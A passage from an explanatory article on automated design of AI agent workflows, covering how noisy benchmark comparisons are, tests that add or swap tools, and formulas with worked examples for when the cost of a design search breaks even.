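On Terminal-Bench, the combined standard deviation is about 4.1 points, so detecting a difference of 3.4 points would take 23 searches with each method. The median lead was 3.4 points in the 171 published results that the researchers collected, and only 6 of those results were averages over more than one search. With a single search per method, a results table would identify the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

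#### Changing the tools and the model

The second test should resemble a change the developer expects. For the burned-area workflow, that could mean switching to another image archive, adding a radar tool or moving to a cheaper model.

The FlowScout study swapped tools for similar ones. Adding tools is a harder test because it gives the agent more wrong choices. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) provides sets of tools, skills or specialist agents that grow over three to six versions. In the last version of its email tasks, an agent has 64 tools and needs about six. A developer can build a small version of this test by adding ten irrelevant tools to the agent's list and running the test set again.

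### When a search pays for itself

The simplest case is a search that makes each query cheaper without changing accuracy. If the search costs C and saves s per query, it breaks even after

n = C ÷ s

queries. AFlow's search on GeoPlan-bench cost about $44. If a search at that price saved 0.2 cents per query, it would break even after 44 ÷ 0.002, or 22,000 queries. (The saving is only an illustration. AFlow's workflow there used six model calls, so it would have cost more per query than a single chain of thought.)

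Most searches aim to raise accuracy, often at a higher cost per query. Let the old workflow cost c₀ per query with accuracy a₀, and the new one c₁ with accuracy a₁. The new workflow has the lower cost per correct answer once

n > C ÷ (c₀ × a₁/a₀ − c₁).

If the bracket is zero or negative, the search never breaks even. Suppose the old workflow costs 1 cent per query and gets 60% right, and the new one costs 1.1 cents and gets 70% right. The bracket is then about 0.067 cents, so a $44 search needs 66,000 queries to break even. If the new workflow costs 1.2 cents instead, the bracket is negative.

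El, Yuksekgonul and Zou used this measure on their four datasets, including the cost of the designer's calls and of scoring candidates. Automatic design became cheaper per correct answer on only two of them, DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the search gave the designer no earlier designs. On MGSM, the same kind of search raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, a relative gain of 35%, but never broke even. This implies that the new agent cost at least 35% more per question than the hand-written one.

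Cost per correct answer is a strict test, and it can be the wrong one. It suits tasks where a program can recognize a wrong answer and try again, as the researchers note. When a wrong answer does harm, or nobody can detect it, the developer should put a value v on each additional correct answer. The search then breaks even after

n = C ÷ (v × (a₁ − a₀) − (c₁ − c₀))

queries. With v at 10 cents, the 1.2-cent workflow that could never break even before does so after 5,500 queries.

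C also includes costs beyond model calls, such as labelling data, checking the result, and earlier searches that produced nothing useful. If an expert spends $1,000 of working time labelling data for the $44 search, the workflow in the first example needs 522,000 queries to repay its cost instead of 22,000. But a developer can sometimes lower c₁ after the search, for instance by running all the steps in one conversation.

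The workflow also has to last long enough to reach the break-even point of 22,000 questions. A fire agency that asks 50 questions a week would take more than eight years to reach it, and its models, prices and image archives would change many times before then. A public service with 10,000 queries a day would reach it on the third day.
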